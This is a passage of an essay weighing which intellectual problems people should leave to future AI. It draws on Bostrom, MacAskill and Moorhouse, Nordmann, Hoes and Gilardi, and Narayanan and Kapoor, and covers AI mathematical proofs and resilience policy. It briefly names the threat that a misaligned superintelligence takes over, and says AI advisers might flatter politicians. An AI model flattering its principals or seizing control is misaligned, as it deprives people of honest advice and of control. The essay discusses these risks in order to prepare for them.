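Bostrom had already allowed for part of this by making an exception for philosophy that helps reduce existential risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples of such questions about digital minds. A digital mind might split into several copies, or someone might switch it off and restore it from a backup, so lawmakers would have to decide what counts as its death. They would also have to decide how to count the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. If each copy had a vote, the minds that copied themselves fastest would gain power.

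Other questions are about how AI systems should behave. Suppose a company trains its system both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. If the president orders something that may be unconstitutional, how sure must the system be before it refuses? Philosophers have argued about similar conflicts of duty for centuries, but an AI company has to give its system some answer before release, even if that answer is only whatever the training happens to produce.

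Few subjects are entirely timeless or entirely urgent. In philosophy, the question of whether free will exists can probably wait, but the question of whether a particular kind of machine can suffer may not, because companies could make millions of them before anyone knows the answer. Bostrom's argument also assumes that people can change subjects without becoming much less effective, but someone brilliant at number theory may be only average at working out what an AI system should refuse to do.

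### The AI proofs of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to solve the kind of famous problem Bostrom had suggested leaving to them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) includes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle around. In November, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, by the researcher Sophie Huiberts, described AI solutions to what Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came that month.

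These results strongly support Bostrom's claim that much of pure mathematics could wait. Someone who began work on the local smoothing conjecture in 2014 and proved it in 2024 would have spent ten years of a first-rate career bringing the answer forward by about two years. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in February 2025, and mathematicians celebrated the proof as one of the great results of the century. By Bostrom's measure, it brought the answer forward by about 20 months, or more if the later AI proof used their ideas.

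Bostrom's advice works if a few mathematicians switch while the rest carry on. The AI systems learned from centuries of human mathematics, so if every mathematician had stopped in 2014, the systems would have had less to learn from, and nobody knows how much later their proofs would have come.

The results also leave many problems unsolved. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It published solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. People had posed those problems in advance, so the proofs don't show that AI can find the next good question, which Haggstrom's reader considered more important.

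Some pure mathematics is time-sensitive too. Anthropic's attack on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards also came in November, while governments and companies were still moving to those standards. People would want to know about any weakness in them a year sooner.

It's much harder to draw conclusions about philosophy. A mathematician can give a proof to Lean, a program that checks every step. About 45 percent of OpenAI's October papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). No program can check an argument about whether a machine deserves rights, so even if an AI system gave a better answer than any philosopher, people would have trouble telling it from one that was only more persuasive. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI systems will earn trust on questions with checkable answers, including mathematics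 and forecasts, and that this trust could extend to harder questions. Success at mathematics makes that more plausible, but it's weak evidence that the same system has good judgement about values.

Questions about strategy are hard for a different reason. The answers depend on what particular governments and companies will do, and the facts change while people are still thinking. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows very little about whether a treaty will hold. The proofs also test only half of Bostrom's argument. They show that the mathematicians who switched subjects in 2014 gave up less than they might have feared, but whether the switch did any good depends on what they achieved in AI safety.

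### When future AI would come too late

If AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps people should leave most other problems to it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a common version of this view, which holds that people should work only on giving superintelligence the right goals. The reasoning is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems for us.

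They accept this reasoning for some projects. If AI will soon speed up the search for new drugs, people looking for candidates by hand today make a difference only until then. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology for shaping people's preferences, to arrive late in a period of very fast progress, so they see limited value in preparing for them now. They would still like a few people to become experts, in case these technologies affect other problems.

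The drug example shows why it matters to define the task narrowly. Searching for a candidate drug is mostly thinking and computing, but testing it on patients takes years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics. Expanding the capacity to run trials may therefore be a better use of the next few years than looking for one more molecule.

In their view, people shouldn't leave a problem to future AI under any of three conditions.

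*The problem arises before AI can deal with it.* AI that is good at persuasion may come before AI that can protect public debate from it. Someone might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because it would belong to the people who had taken over. Sometimes the best early work is to delay the problem. For example, countries could agree not to send probes beyond the solar system until everyone has had time to think with AI's help.

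Some questions should come first because the chance to act on them will end soon. Countries are already setting norms on autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last important space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, however clever the advisers are. Politicians and company heads usually stay in office for years, so the people in charge at a critical moment will mostly be those who already had the job.

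Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner would control all the world's resources. If a country values a share *s* of those resources at √*s*, half of them is worth 0.71 and all of them is worth 1. A country with an even chance of winning expects 0.5 from the race, so it should prefer an agreement to split the resources equally. Once it believes its chance is above 71 percent, it expects more from racing and would no longer accept the equal split. The real choice is far more complicated, and each side would need a way to hold the other to its promise.

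*Early work changes the help that AI gives.* Collecting good data on a problem could make AI useful for it months sooner, a long time if progress is very fast. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing, British and American officials working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best AI models, and changing the rules and training staff takes time. Early work can also affect whether AI advisers flatter politicians or point out their mistakes, and whether only a few company leaders have access to the best advice.

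Together with Bostrom's advice, this sorts some of the work as follows:

| Work | Leave it to later AI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving conjectures with no urgent use | Mostly | A few years' delay costs little |
| Searching for drug candidates by hand | Mostly | AI will soon do it much faster |
| Preparing for advanced nanotechnology | Mostly | It will probably come late |
| Deciding what protection digital minds need | No | Early laws may last |
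| Agreeing on rules for outer space | No | Negotiations come first |
| Preventing a takeover by people with AI | No | It could happen before superintelligence exists |
| Preparing governments to use AI advice | No | Rules and training take years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many large challenges, and nearly all meet at least one of the conditions, partly because any of them might lead to lock-in. People who can work on only one problem therefore need some further way to choose. Ord's warning about nearsightedness also applies to several of these projects. For example, a law for digital minds drafted today may not suit the minds that companies eventually build.

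People who put a question off should decide in advance when to return to it. One of Grace's readers suggested that AI researchers who thought safety work premature could name a test result or expert forecast that would make them start. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar trigger for governments, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Grace's reader recognised the danger that technical work might become possible only after it's too late to help. As with Mosca's rule, the trigger has to leave enough time to prepare.

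### Nordmann's complaint about "if" and "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to spending people's time this way. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement, which many ethicists were then discussing as if they were about to arrive. He described sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. "If people could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is like murder" is reasonable. But it can lose the "if" and turn into "anyone who doubts that research will stop ageing is complicit in murder".

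Assuming that a technology will arrive means setting its probability to 1 in an expected-value calculation. If the real probability is 2 percent, this makes the problem look 50 times as important as it is.

Nordmann found an example in the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate at something like the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that the trend would continue. He was right that the goal would not be reached by 2020, but it was less remote than he thought. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation.

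He also argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on incredible futures while important things happen unnoticed. His example was deep brain stimulation, which treats tremor or severe depression through implanted electrodes. It already changed patients' moods as soon as it was switched on, and he thought it deserved more attention than machines that might one day read thoughts.

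Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that imagining 2050 without human-level AI requires a big assumption, so it's important to consider that such machines might exist by then. Nordmann objected that this treats not knowing that something is impossible as reason enough to take it seriously. He had a point about the logic, because the same reasoning would support preparing for desktop nanofactories, which are still very far off. But human-level AI was a bad example. Nineteen years later it looks close, and anyone who took his advice to ignore the possibility would have lost a lot of time.

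In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every speculative scenario, scientists would have no ethical guidance while deciding what to develop, and some of the most important projects in ethics would have to be abandoned. She thought people should choose subjects by how much working on them would promote what is valuable, not by how speculative they are. Even an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring up values and questions that nobody would otherwise have raised.

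Roache's answer is better as a principle than as a guide to action, because following it requires some idea of how likely each scenario is and how much one's work would help. Enthusiasts get those estimates wrong when they drop the "if". Nordmann offered a more practical test. He wanted people to ignore the imagined future and look at the visions that researchers use to justify work that already has funding. In 2007, applying that test meant turning attention away from thinking machines. By 2026, several of the world's richest companies were spending enormous sums with the stated aim of building them, so advanced AI is now a present concern under Nordmann's test.

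### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Nordmann didn't measure how scarce ethical concern is. In 2023, the journal *Nature* made the same complaint in an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already doing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. People can care about both only if concern for one doesn't use up concern for the other, which researchers can test.

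In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

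The headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These are the effects of the same headlines on how people saw *present* harms. The adjusted *p*-value accounts for the researchers' many comparisons, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
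|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | Study 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Study 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Study 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Study 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | Study 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Study 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the changes are the opposite of what the distraction theory predicts. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance. It didn't recur in the larger third study, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people care noticeably less about bias or lost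 jobs.

The survey results show much less about how institutions divide money and working time. Somebody filling in a survey can rate every risk highly, but a foundation with a fixed budget can't fund every project, and a parliamentary committee has limited days for hearings. The participants were also members of the public who read some headlines once, whereas officials and grantmakers may hear about extinction from colleagues for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the results don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

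To measure distraction of that kind, a researcher would have to find out where the money and people would otherwise have gone. If 100 people start working on extinction risks and 20 of them would otherwise have worked on present harms, work on present harms loses 20 people. If the new subject also attracts donors who pay for 30 people to study bias, work on present harms gains ten people overall. Hoes and Gilardi's data can't show which of these cases applies.

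### Resilience instead of prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would prefer governments to prepare for trouble in general rather than for one imagined catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it. They call the risk that AI might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals "speculative."

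They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on a collision course or not, and more measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative. A 10 percent chance of war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so further study won't remove the uncertainty.

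Narayanan and Kapoor also think that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too poorly founded to guide policy. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but for AI there are no similar past events and no precise model, so estimates vary enormously. Nobody can reliably calculate the effects of the policies either, and some policies might make things worse. For instance, keeping powerful AI in a few hands could help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which Narayanan and Kapoor fear more. They add that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

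Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm when it comes. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, and companies that sell DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whoever designed them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of measure: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that good defences need, taking steps that help whatever course AI takes, and taking steps that make sense only if people remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to gather much better evidence, for example on how criminals actually use AI.

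Much of this would meet Bostrom's criterion of being good in many scenarios. The disagreement is over which scenarios to include. For example, releasing AI models openly makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it could make a dangerous superintelligence harder to stop.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replied that the distinction between speculative and other risks doesn't make sense, because nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. The AI Futures Project also argued that the distinction would be a bad guide even if it did make sense. For example, the asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's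 definition, and astronomers observed it urgently until they could rule out a collision in 2032. A speculative risk can therefore be a reason to do research sooner, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's own call for better evidence.

The project's other main objection is about how strong the threat is. Good passwords and spam filters protect people well against ordinary criminals, but hardly at all against a determined foreign intelligence service. The project thinks that ordinary defences would work against AI systems near the human level, which would give people time to find something better, but would fail against much more capable systems. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but denies that gradual effects make AI normal and argues that countries need strong defences precisely because AI is so unusual.

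Choosing resilience still involves a judgement of probability. Suppose a government can spend a sum on general defences that do 5 units of good in any case, or on a specific plan that does 100 units of good if AI is catastrophically dangerous and none otherwise. The specific plan is better if the chance of that danger is above 5 percent. A government that refuses to estimate the chance and always buys general defences is acting as if the chance were below 5 percent. This may well be sensible when estimates range so widely. The calculation also assumes that the specific plan would work, which Ord's point about nearsightedness gives some reason to doubt.

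In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answering a critic who thought AI dangerous enough for governments to restrict what companies may release. They objected that such measures restrict people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government. Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes these objections, though he doesn't really agree with them. The first objection is hardest to accept when the danger might be irreversible.

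The essay also discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. General preparation competes for attention too, and it rarely has an exciting story behind it. Moving to quantum-safe encryption, for example, is an ordinary form of resilience with a known threat and official deadlines, yet US agencies have been slow to prepare for it.
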